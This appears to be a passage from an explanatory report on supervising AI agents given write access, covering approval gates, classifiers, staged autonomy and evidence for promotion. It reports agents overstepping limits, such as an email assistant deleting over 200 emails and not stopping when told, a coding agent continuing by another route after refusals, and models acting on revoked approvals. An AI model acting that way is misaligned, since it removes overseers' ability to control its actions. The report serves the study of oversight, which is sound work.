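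The engineers can avoid most of this by giving the agent a read replica, a separate copy that the database keeps up to date. A slow query there doesn't affect the checkout, and sales reports rarely need data from the last few seconds. A time limit on each query also helps, but a PostgreSQL user can normally change the limit for their own connection. An agent that can run code could therefore raise it, so the engineers need a separate program that cancels long queries.

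Reading can cost money too. If a data service charges $6 per terabyte searched, a query that searches two terabytes costs $12. An agent that runs revised versions of that query 300 times overnight spends $3,600. The retailer can limit this by setting a spending cap at the service.

A step that runs far too long may produce no error message. During a test of Pegasus AI Studio, a step that normally fetched data in seconds occupied a machine for forty minutes while the status page showed no failure. Thareja and colleagues added a check that flags a step once it has run for at least ten minutes and five times longer than usual.

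### Drafts and proposals

An agent that prepares an action for a person to carry out still provides much of the value of one that does the work itself. If an engineer needs 50 minutes to find out why the sales job failed and five minutes to apply the fix, an agent that only finds the cause still saves most of the time.

OpenAI describes a coding agent that reads a private code repository, runs approved tests and opens a draft pull request, which is a proposed change for others to review. The agent has no permission to merge the change. It may waste time or propose something harmful, but the change doesn't reach production unless somebody accepts it.

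When a read-only agent proposes a change, a person makes it with their own credentials. This is stricter than an approval gate, where a fault could let the agent's action through, because the agent has no credentials that would let it make the change itself.

An agent that only writes drafts may still need a small amount of write access to save them. For instance, it might need permission to create a separate branch in the code repository, but not to change the main one. Some email services use a single permission for creating drafts and sending them, so the retailer can have the agent return only the text and let ordinary software save it in the drafts folder.

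The manager's complaint is more justified when carrying out the action is most of the work. If an agent prepares 3,000 small refunds and an employee spends ten seconds entering each one, the job takes over eight hours. The employee could instead check the total and the list of customers, then submit all the refunds as one batch. Proposals also work poorly for urgent tasks, since a restart suggested at two in the morning helps little if nobody reads the suggestion until eight.

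Proposals protect the retailer only if people read them. An engineer who pastes a suggested command into a terminal without reading it may do more damage than the agent could have done with limited write access, because her account probably has broader permissions.

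## Human approval before an action

An agent needs some write access of its own when it has more actions to take than a person could carry out by hand. An approval gate can still require a person to decide on the important actions before they run. The protection this gives depends on the software that holds each action until it is approved and on how well the person judges it.

### Before, afterwards or on a warning sign

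With approval before execution, the agent takes an action only after a person accepts it. With review afterwards, the agent acts first and a person checks the result. With escalation, the agent works alone until software detects a warning sign, stops the agent and calls a person.

| When a person checks | Example at the retailer | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | An engineer approves each change to the live price list | The engineer recognises a bad request |
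| Afterwards | A manager reads yesterday's new product descriptions every morning | Errors stay recoverable for at least a day |
| On a warning sign | Software pauses the agent after several blocked actions in a row | The sign appears before the harm |

In the "auto mode" of Anthropic's Claude Code, a separate model, the classifier, checks risky tool calls in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the software stops the agent and escalates to the user after the classifier blocks three calls in a row or twenty in a session. A single disastrous call that the classifier allows doesn't trigger escalation, so escalation mainly catches agents that keep attempting calls the classifier blocks.

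One check can belong to two of these types. A developer who reviews an agent's proposed code change does so after the agent writes it but before it is merged. The type matters less than whether she checks before the effect that would be hard to undo.

### One database change through a gate

Suppose a supplier stops making 38 of the retailer's garden products. A manager asks an agent to mark them as discontinued, which removes them from the online shop. The agent can read the product table, but only the gate's software has a credential to change it.

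Operators can set a rule that any database command affecting more than ten products goes to an engineer. Software applies the rule whether or not the agent considers the change important. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend a fixed order for such rules. Software first refuses forbidden actions, then allows actions on a low-risk list, and sends everything else to a person. They sort actions by how much damage a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it.

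The system that the agent is trying to change can enforce the outright refusals itself. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) gives an example for Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines. The Kubernetes server rejects any request from an agent to delete a program or cut it to zero running copies, even if the agent gets around the gate with a stolen credential. Narasimha reports no measurements of how well the design works in practice.

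The gate's software holds the agent's command and performs a dry run on a copy of the product table. The engineer then sees:

- the exact command, with every value filled in
- the name of the database it would change
- the number of products affected, with their status before and after
- how to undo the change, and for how long that will work
- the manager's original request

The dry run shows that the command would remove 412 products, because the agent selected everything from that supplier instead of the 38 discontinued items. The command is a single plausible line, so an engineer who saw only the command might have approved it. The engineer rejects it, the agent submits a narrower one, and the second dry run lists the right 38.

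*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends that permission requests show whether and how people can reverse an action. The agent's justification should be less prominent. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from the classifier so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. People can be persuaded too, so the gate should label the explanation as the agent's and show the manager's request beside it.

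If nobody responds to an approval request, the gate should reject the command. The garden products can wait until morning, but a failed sales job may not be able to, so requiring approval to restart it only makes sense if somebody is on call.

### What an approval covers

The engineer approved one command with one known result. Her approval should allow that command to run once, expire after perhaps 15 minutes, and lapse if anyone edits those products first. Otherwise the agent could run a different command under the same approval, or run the approved one after the facts have changed.

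Both faults have occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories about faults, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover the action that ran. In the other five, the approval remained valid after a change that should have cancelled it, such as a rewrite of the approved script.

Santos-Grueiro requires one complete approval to meet every condition at the moment the change takes effect, because checking each condition separately can let through a change that has no valid approval. Suppose an engineer approves a change to version 7 of the price list, and a colleague then edits the list, making it version 8. A second engineer approves the change for version 8 but withdraws the approval an hour later. The software checks whether there is a live approval and whether there is an approval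 for the current version. The first engineer's approval satisfies the first check and the second engineer's withdrawn approval satisfies the second, so the change goes through even though no live approval covers version 8.

The agent can't be relied on to check that an approval still holds. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which an approval, or a fact behind it, changed before the agent acted. The instructions stated the authorisation rule. When no notice of the change arrived, all five models mostly went ahead without authority, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change. Timely notices prevented nearly all such actions by three of the models and fewer by the other two.

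In a related coding test, three models tried to publish code after somebody had silently revoked the approval. A publishing service that checked only the code's version accepted all twelve attempts, and one that also checked the approval accepted none. After eleven of the twelve refusals, the agent published to a test site, which its instructions had authorised as an alternative.

One developer told Salerno and colleagues that after he refused several requests from a coding agent, it stopped asking and continued by another route. He couldn't tell whether that route respected the limits he had set. The researchers suggest letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. The retailer's engineer would refuse only the action if the command selected too many products, but would rule out the approach if the retailer had decided to keep selling its remaining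 stock.

### Why an instruction to ask first is not a gate

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can manage a user's email. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which a user had told it only to suggest deletions. The assistant then condensed the earlier conversation to fit the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, a step called compaction. The condensed version left out the user's instruction, and the assistant deleted more than 200 emails.

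According to Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the user was a safety researcher, and the agent did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was part of the conversation, and nothing outside it held back the deletions. If the mail software had queued every deletion for her approval, the loss of the instruction would have left her with 200 unwanted requests, but her emails would still have been in her inbox.

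A newer model might follow such an instruction. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident, GPT-5.6-luna deleted nothing improperly in 30 repeated sessions. Models also sometimes ask for permission when no gate requires it. In the rebuilt version of the Replit incident, both Codex CLI and Claude Code asked because of the freeze on changes. An instruction to ask first is therefore worth giving, since it can reduce the number of bad requests that reach the gate, but it fails when the agent's judgement does.

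### Approval by a nearly ideal reviewer

Wang and colleagues also tested an actual approval step, in which a simulated user confirmed or declined the agent's actions. They ran 27 sessions this way with each of the five models, and no session caused harm.

The effect of confirmation on task completion is less clear. Four of the five models finished a larger share of their tasks with confirmation than without any defence. GPT-5.6-luna finished a smaller share, probably because it sometimes stopped at the confirmation step or the simulated user declined something the task needed.

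| Model | Tasks finished with confirmation | Tasks finished without a defence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 7 of 27 (26%) | 94 of 234 (40%) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 17 of 27 (63%) | 143 of 250 (57%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 of 27 (78%) | 154 of 234 (66%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 21 of 27 (78%) | 120 of 234 (51%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 of 27 (81%) | 134 of 234 (57%) |

The two columns come from different mixes of incidents, so the table can't show that confirmation helped four models or that it hurt the fifth. But the table still counts against the assumption that requiring confirmation always reduces the amount of work an agent finishes.

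The absence of harm is stronger evidence about the approval gate than about how real people would use it. The simulated user approved only actions that the task had asked for, and it never got bored, hurried or confused. The team tested attacks designed to get past other defences, but not this one. Over only 27 sessions, a model that caused harm in 10% of them on average would still have a 6% chance of causing none.

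A real reviewer may also miss the danger. In the reconstruction of the Replit incident, the harmful request is to run the project's tests, and many engineers would approve it unless a dry run or a warning showed them the consequence.

### How people review

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. Most (77%) said they pay closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and people probably overstate how carefully they read.

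Usage records suggest that users rarely refuse permission requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted 93% of them, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Plans may be easier to judge than commands, or they may need more correction.

An approval rate can't show how many harmful requests people miss. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of all requests. To measure how often reviewers catch harmful requests, researchers have to include some that they know are harmful.

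Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what, and approving the command had no effect. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

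Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers rejected six of the commands it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked in this test only to 89.6%.

These numbers warrant caution because Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it run for longer. The testers also had no code of their own at stake, so engineers protecting their own database might do better. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and a command that selects 412 products instead of 38 is harder to spot.

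Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have done different work.

Yan studied 113 people outside the software industry as they supervised an agent that handled email, travel and purchases in an online simulation. The agent took 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action, and another saw only those that a model had flagged. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading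 private data.

| | Approve every action | Model flags actions | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Excess actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Excess actions blocked overall | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The model flagged all seven excess actions, so the errors in the group that used it came entirely from human decisions. Participants who set their own rules did worst at blocking, mostly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved the actions when asked. All three groups still reported a high sense of control, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that an approval step works.

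Some of these approvals were reasonable. Thirty of the 34 people who reviewed every action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which went beyond the task but would have done little harm. They approved 32% of the other excess actions, and 12 of them let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet. The simulation had no real consequences. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the group with its own rules, so the comparison with that group wasn't fully randomised.

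Yan's participants caught far more than Anthropic's testers. The participants saw an average of 10 to 18 plain-language requests, depending on the group, and more than a third were excessive, whereas the testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Rare errors and technical wording probably make review harder, though neither study tested this directly.

People also take shortcuts when they review an agent's work afterwards. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from one large technology company. The developers rarely watched agents work and put more effort into setting limits, planning with the agent and reviewing the result. In review, many took the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct,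 or skimmed the changes. Some trusted the agent when they didn't know the programming library it used.

These shortcuts save time and may be good enough for a prototype, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault. For example, an agent could follow an approved plan to "mark discontinued products" by running a command that selects 412 of them. Approving the plan can help the retailer catch misunderstandings early, but a person still needs to approve the command before it runs.

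### Reviewing 200 actions or ten

Suppose the retailer's agent takes 200 actions a day, of which two (1%) are harmful. One is among the day's ten most consequential actions and would cost $10,000. The other would cost $50. If the engineer reviews every action, each review takes 30 seconds. If only the ten most consequential actions need approval, the engineer can spend two minutes on each.

| | All 200, alert reviewer | All 200, tired reviewer | Only ten, alert reviewer |
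|---|---|---|---|
| Review time per day | 100 minutes | 100 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Share of reviewed errors caught | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Harmful actions missed per day | 0.2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Expected loss per day | $1,005 | $5,025 | $1,050 |

The narrow gate misses slightly more errors than the tired reviewer, but most of them are $50 errors, so the losses are about a fifth as large. They are only $45 a day higher than with an alert reviewer checking everything. If the engineer's time costs $60 an hour, the narrow gate saves $80 a day in review time, which more than covers the extra losses.

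This result depends on the operators choosing the right ten actions. If their rule missed one in ten of the $10,000 errors, the narrow gate's expected loss would rise to $1,950 a day. It would match the tired reviewer's loss if the rule missed about 44% of those errors.

It also depends on the engineer being more alert when she has fewer requests. If she caught only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, the expected loss would be about $8,700 a day with either arrangement. A narrow gate would then save 80 minutes of her time but wouldn't prevent any more harm.

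Evidence is mixed on whether fewer requests make people more careful. Anthropic's testers did worse as requests accumulated, which supports the idea, but even early in a session they missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. In Yan's study, the groups with fewer requests approved a larger share of the excess actions they saw. Fewer requests give the reviewer time to think, but she also needs a dry run or something similar that makes the error visible.

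To measure how often reviewers catch harmful requests, the retailer's engineers could occasionally put one in the queue, as in Anthropic's experiment, with software that prevents it from running. If a reviewer accepts 10 of 20 such requests, the retailer should plan for a catch rate of about 50% or improve the information that requests show.

### The dispute over approving every action

Anthropic argues that asking users to approve every command forces them to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Many respond by turning off the checks. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. In August 2026, the company made auto mode the default for several of its plans.

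The classifier also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its user's request. When it missed one, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions.

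Both of Anthropic's posts still advise careful human review of high-stakes changes to infrastructure. Similarly, the six agencies ask for approval of high-impact actions, but not of every action.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that working with agents erodes the skills and attention that oversight requires. They draw on the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which an operator gets less practice as the machine does more, and so is less prepared when it fails. An engineer who hasn't written a database command for a year may no longer notice when an agent's command selects too many products.

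Some of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues describe a milder version of this. One took a long time to change a font size because an agent had written the code. However, much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from other kinds of automation or from uses of AI such as essay writing. Their paper argues for a position and doesn't measure how quickly people who approve agents' actions lose their skills.

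Their remedies include adding pauses at important decisions, training reviewers to recognise fatigue, rotating reviewers and having them regularly practise the underlying work. These remedies suit systems in which few actions need approval. An engineer can pause over ten requests a day, but with 200 she would probably look for a way to turn the pauses off.

The views are therefore compatible on high-impact actions. Anthropic and the agencies want a person to decide, and Mitchell and colleagues want that person to be able to decide well. The views conflict more over routine actions. Anthropic would leave most of these to a classifier, which gives people less practice at deciding. Narasimha objects that classifiers can make harm less likely but cannot rule it out, and would rely on limits that hold even if an attacker controls the agent.

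The retailer can combine these approaches. It can limit the agent's credentials to block actions the agent never needs, and use a classifier to check routine actions whose errors are recoverable. It can send the ten consequential requests to engineers who take turns reviewing them and who still make some database changes themselves.

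## Moving from read access to write access

The retailer can change its rules as it learns how an agent behaves. Staged expansion means widening an agent's permissions step by step when the evidence supports it, and narrowing them after failures. But good performance at one stage is weaker evidence of how the agent will perform at the next than it seems.

### Four stages

Suppose the retailer runs its online shop on Kubernetes and wants an agent to deal with faults in the checkout program. The agent can gain permissions in four stages.

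| Stage | What the agent does when the checkout fails | What the engineers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Reads the logs and reports a likely cause | How often its diagnoses are right |
| Propose | Also writes a fix, which an engineer reviews and applies | Whether its fixes are sound |
| Write with approval | Restarts the checkout after an engineer approves that restart | Whether its actions work in the live system |
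| Write within limits | Restarts the checkout by itself, at most twice an hour; an engineer reviews the log next morning | How it behaves when nobody checks first |

During the first two stages, the engineers can run the agent in shadow mode, where it works on live alerts and records what it would do while people handle the fault. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that help run online services, recommends shadow mode first and supervised actions next. The agent should also succeed repeatedly in canary tests, where its changes reach only a small part of the live system, before it acts without approval. The survey bases promotion on what the agent has already done with its permissions, so a stronger model alone isn't enough reason to promote it.

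The limits matter most at the fourth stage. If the checkout is failing because its database is down, restarting the checkout won't help, and an agent that keeps restarting it will interrupt the few customers who can still pay. Narasimha considers such loops the most likely harm from agents on Kubernetes, because they don't require an attacker. His framework caps the number of changes an agent can make in a given time. It also includes a circuit breaker, which stops the agent and hands over to a person after repeated failed repairs or refused requests, or when a change doesn't improve the problem that triggered it.

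One agent can be at different stages for different actions. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a design for companies that use many agents, lets a sales agent assess potential customers by itself but only draft its side of a contract negotiation. Similarly, the retailer's agent could restart the checkout within limits but still only propose changes to the database.

### Permissions that depend on the environment

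Software companies commonly run several copies of a system. Engineers experiment in the development environment, run final tests in staging, and serve customers from production. Under Narasimha's framework, the same agent has different permissions in each environment.

| Kind of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person merges it |
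| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, and people are notified | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

A mistaken restart in development wastes a minute of an engineer's time, but the same command in production on a Saturday afternoon stops customers from paying. A single rule for both environments would be too strict in development or too loose in production. Varying the rule by environment also lets the agent build a record of real write actions where mistakes do little harm. It could make hundreds of changes in development before it touches the live shop.

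This only works if each environment has its own credentials and data, unlike the app that Replit's agent was building for Jason Lemkin.

Narasimha's framework requires approval before an agent changes production directly, so a retailer that allowed automatic restarts there would be going further than he recommends. That could be reasonable, because restarts are easy to limit and a failed one is noticeable within minutes.

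### AWS's scoring scheme

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a way to automate promotion and demotion. Software scores each agent from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. The score is a weighted average of five measures.

| Measure | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | Whether the agent completed tasks correctly |
| Safety | 20% | Whether it kept to its boundaries and permitted tools |
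| Consistency | 20% | Whether its use of tools stayed predictable |
| Compliance | 20% | Whether it gave reasons before acting and followed the rules |
| Efficiency | 15% | Whether it avoided needless retries and waste |

The score determines the agent's tier. Every new agent starts in the lowest tier, however well it did in tests.

| Tier | Score | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | Read and list only |
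| T2, supervised | 41–70 | Can also write; a person approves high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | Can execute and modify; software flags anomalies for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | Full access; people audit afterwards |

To enter a tier, an agent must keep its score at least five points above the bottom of that tier's range for the whole 50-action window. For example, it needs 76 to enter T3 but drops back at 71. The gap stops an agent near the boundary from flipping between tiers.

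Relying on the average alone would be dangerous, because an agent with perfect marks on the other four measures and zero for safety would score 80 and reach the trusted tier. AWS therefore immediately demotes any agent that falls below a separate safety floor, whatever its total. If operators reject 30% of an agent's proposed actions, its safety mark can't exceed 70.

Other parts of the design fit the advice on enforcement. A gateway outside the agent applies each tier's permissions, so the agent can't move itself to a higher tier by ignoring an instruction. The system also mixes in a few artificial test cases with known correct behaviour and checks which tools the agent used and in what order.

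AWS sells the services that the scheme runs on. It doesn't report results from using the scheme, explain how it chose the weights or say where to set the safety floor. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026), which simulates a similar scoring rule, says its weights and thresholds are design values that nobody has calibrated against real agents. Deployers should treat AWS's numbers as uncalibrated too.

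The scheme's larger weakness is that it scores the agent as a whole. An agent in T1 can only read, so all 50 actions in its window are reads. It could therefore get permission to write after 50 good log lookups, although it has never written anything.

### How much evidence promotion needs

Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* on each action, and that each action is independent of the others. The chance that it completes *n* actions without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

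(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, cites papers from 1981 and 1983 for it. The rule gives a 95% upper bound, which means that if the true failure rate were any higher, a record this long with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

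| Actions without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent with fifty clean actions, the length of AWS's window, could therefore still have a failure rate of nearly 6%. With ten, the rate could be about one in four. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) makes this point in criticizing the common rule that ten clean approvals are enough, but Taneja and Weber admit that their own product still uses ten by default.

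After ten actions without a failure, someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely should put the chance that the next action will fail at one in twelve, or about 8%. This chance is different from the bound. A short record can't distinguish an excellent agent from a fairly bad one.

Testing an agent until it completes a set number of actions in a row without failure provides even weaker evidence. An agent that fails 5% of the time will, on average, complete its first run of 50 actions without failure after about 240 actions. Engineers can avoid this problem by choosing the number of trials in advance and counting every failure. With one failure, they would need about 4,700 actions to support an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, compared with 3,000 if there were no failures.

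The more harm a mistake would do, the lower the bound has to be. Suppose the agent changes the number of running copies of the checkout program 1,000 times a month, and the retailer will accept an expected loss of $1,000 a month from mistakes.

| Cost of one bad adjustment | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean actions needed |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 20% | 14 |
| $500 | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.0001% | About 3 million |

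The retailer can collect 14 clean adjustments in less than a day, but 3 million would take 250 years, so it can't wait for a record that would justify removing approval for the most harmful actions. Taneja and Weber sort agents' actions into 33 classes and never allow 13 of them to run unattended, including destructive commands and changes to access rights. AWS's top tier, by contrast, gives agents full access.

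Rare actions have a similar problem even when the harm is moderate. If the checkout needs two restarts a week, the agent will take about seven months to complete the 59 clean restarts needed for a 5% bound. Reaching 0.1% would take 29 years. The retailer can reduce the risk more by limiting the damage a bad restart can do, for example by letting the agent restart only one copy of the checkout at a time.

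Collecting the evidence also takes reviewers' time. If a single failure resets the count, an agent that fails 5% of the time needs 392 approvals on average to reach 59 clean ones in a row, according to Taneja and Weber. By the same formula, an agent that fails 0.5% of the time needs about 69. A good agent can therefore be promoted fairly quickly, but hundreds of requests could tire the reviewers whose decisions form the record.

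### Why a good record may not carry over

The rule of three gives the best case because it assumes that the agent will face the same kind of work under the same conditions, and promotion to write access changes those conditions.

An agent's performance with read access doesn't test how it will perform with write access. According to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, agents with few permissions mainly do damage by wasting time and giving misleading explanations. Once agents can act, unsafe changes and delayed rollbacks matter more. The system may also change between an agent's check and its action. For example, an agent might confirm that a second copy of the checkout is healthy, but that copy could fail before the agent restarts the first. A read-only agent never faces this problem, so its record contains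 no evidence of how it would handle it. The survey's assessment of these risks is qualitative and includes no measured failure rates.

A record of approved actions has a different limitation. Taneja and Weber point out that a human reviewed every counted action and may have caught the bad ones. The record therefore measures how the agent and reviewer perform together, but the retailer needs to know how the agent performs alone. Taneja and Weber know of no way to work that out from the approval record.

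The count also includes only the failures that somebody notices. The same problem arises when a medical trial reports no side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to such evidence, advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the retailer's checks detect only half of the agent's failures, 3,000 actions with no detected failures support an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

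Rare conditions may be missing from the record. If one job in a thousand contains a hazard, such as a test suite that uses the live database, the agent has a 95% chance of not encountering it in its first 50 jobs. An agent that started in February also has no record yet of working with the checkout during the Christmas rush.

Related actions provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Suppose the agent took 3,000 actions without an error while handling 30 faults. If the actions within each fault tend to succeed or fail together, the record provides evidence closer to that of 30 independent trials than 3,000, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 10%. Jarmak reports first publishing too narrow a margin of error for a test of 370 pairs of coding tasks, because the calculation treated the pairs as independent although they came from only 46 code repositories.

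A new model or prompt can make an agent's past record irrelevant. *SINGED* (2026) tests whether agents cause forbidden side effects while doing a task. In one set of matched tests, an agent running the model MiniMax M2.5 failed 17 times out of 18, while the same agent program running the model's successor, M3, failed none. An upgrade could also make an agent fail more often.

Even cosmetic changes to a screen can make an agent less reliable. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested agents that operate ordinary computer programs. A Claude model succeeded on all three attempts at 61% of tasks when the environment stayed the same, and at 56% when its appearance varied between attempts.

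Engineers can rerun old tests after each change to an agent. *AURA* (2026), which describes agents that look for faults in recommendation systems, reports re-evaluating their prompts against past results before every model upgrade. AWS's scheme runs tests whenever someone changes the agent's prompt, configuration or tools, and a single unauthorised tool call in a simulated attack blocks the release.

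### What dry runs and shadow mode can repair

A dry run gives evidence about how an agent would use write access without risking changes to the live system. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai and Yu, 2026) describes GuardedAct, a system that simulates each proposed repair on a model of the live system, carries out low-risk repairs automatically and sends high-risk ones to a person. In the paper's experiments, GuardedAct cut the rate of collateral damage from 25.6% to 5.2% and added about eight seconds to the average recovery time.

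That is a large improvement for eight seconds, but a fifth of the damage remained. A simulation can only reveal effects that it includes. If the retailer's test copy has no real customers, a dry run won't show that a restart empties customers' shopping baskets. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide written with the consultancy Capgemini, warns that test environments can't fully reproduce production.

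Shadow mode runs under live conditions, so it can reveal problems nobody thought to simulate. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a program that monitors a working agent for plausible but invented content. On its first day in shadow mode, the program wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately repeated. Its developers fixed the rule that day, before the mistake could cause daily false alarms, and the program ran for 26 more days without an alarm.

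Those 26 days are good evidence that the fix worked. But by the exact version of the rule of three, the program could still raise a false alarm on as many as about 11% of days, at 95% confidence. The 26 days also don't show how well the program catches real inventions in live use, because it flagged none.

Shadow mode also can't show how an agent would handle the results of its own writes. If the agent would have restarted the checkout but an engineer repaired the database instead, the agent next sees the result of the repair. Nobody learns what the restart would have done or how the agent would have responded. A canary test fills part of this gap by having the agent act on a small scale and deal with the consequences.

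### When to narrow permissions

An agent should gain write access slowly but lose it quickly, because revoking access needlessly causes some inconvenience, while revoking it too late can mean losing a database. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a framework for training agents on the job, requires both evidence and a person's recorded authorisation to promote an agent, but demotes it automatically when quality falls.

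For the retailer's checkout agent, sensible triggers would include:

- a harmful action, or an attempt at a forbidden one
- a detected prompt injection
- a rise in the share of actions that people reject or reverse
- a new model, prompt or tool
- work outside the systems and types of fault on which the agent built its record
- a loss of monitoring, so that engineers can no longer see what the agent does

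Several of these mean that the agent's record no longer describes the agent or the conditions it works in, not that the agent has done anything wrong. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* would return an agent to shadow mode after a change in monitoring coverage, until tests re-establish the evidence. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, would demote an agent if repeated tests show that a model upgrade has pushed an error measure past its limit.

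When engineers demote an agent, they have to change its credentials as well as its instructions. They also need a plan for work in progress. An agent that loses write access while moving the checkout to a new server could leave it half moved, so the software should finish the current change, reverse it, or hand it to a person.

### How much autonomy people give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how people expand agents' autonomy when they decide for themselves. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, which other companies' software uses to run Claude, and data from Claude Code, a single product used mostly for programming. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but couldn't link the API calls into sessions.

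People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

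Anthropic interprets the data to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for problems instead. Other explanations also fit the data. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February was a heavy user and may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. In 17% of them, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

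In the API sample, 80% of tool calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is about 8,000 calls in the sample. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a job of 40 actions would have a 27% chance of including at least one.

Claude made these judgements, and Anthropic's staff couldn't inspect the underlying data because of privacy rules. In Anthropic's checks, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figure is probably below 73%. Claude also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, and many of the riskiest calls were probably security tests. An agent could look unsupervised to Claude if its owner reviewed its work in another program. The 0.8% is therefore a rough estimate of how common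 irreversible actions are among Anthropic's customers, and a retailer should count its own agent's actions instead.

### Whether agents get too little latitude

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, so users were apparently giving existing models more autonomy. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

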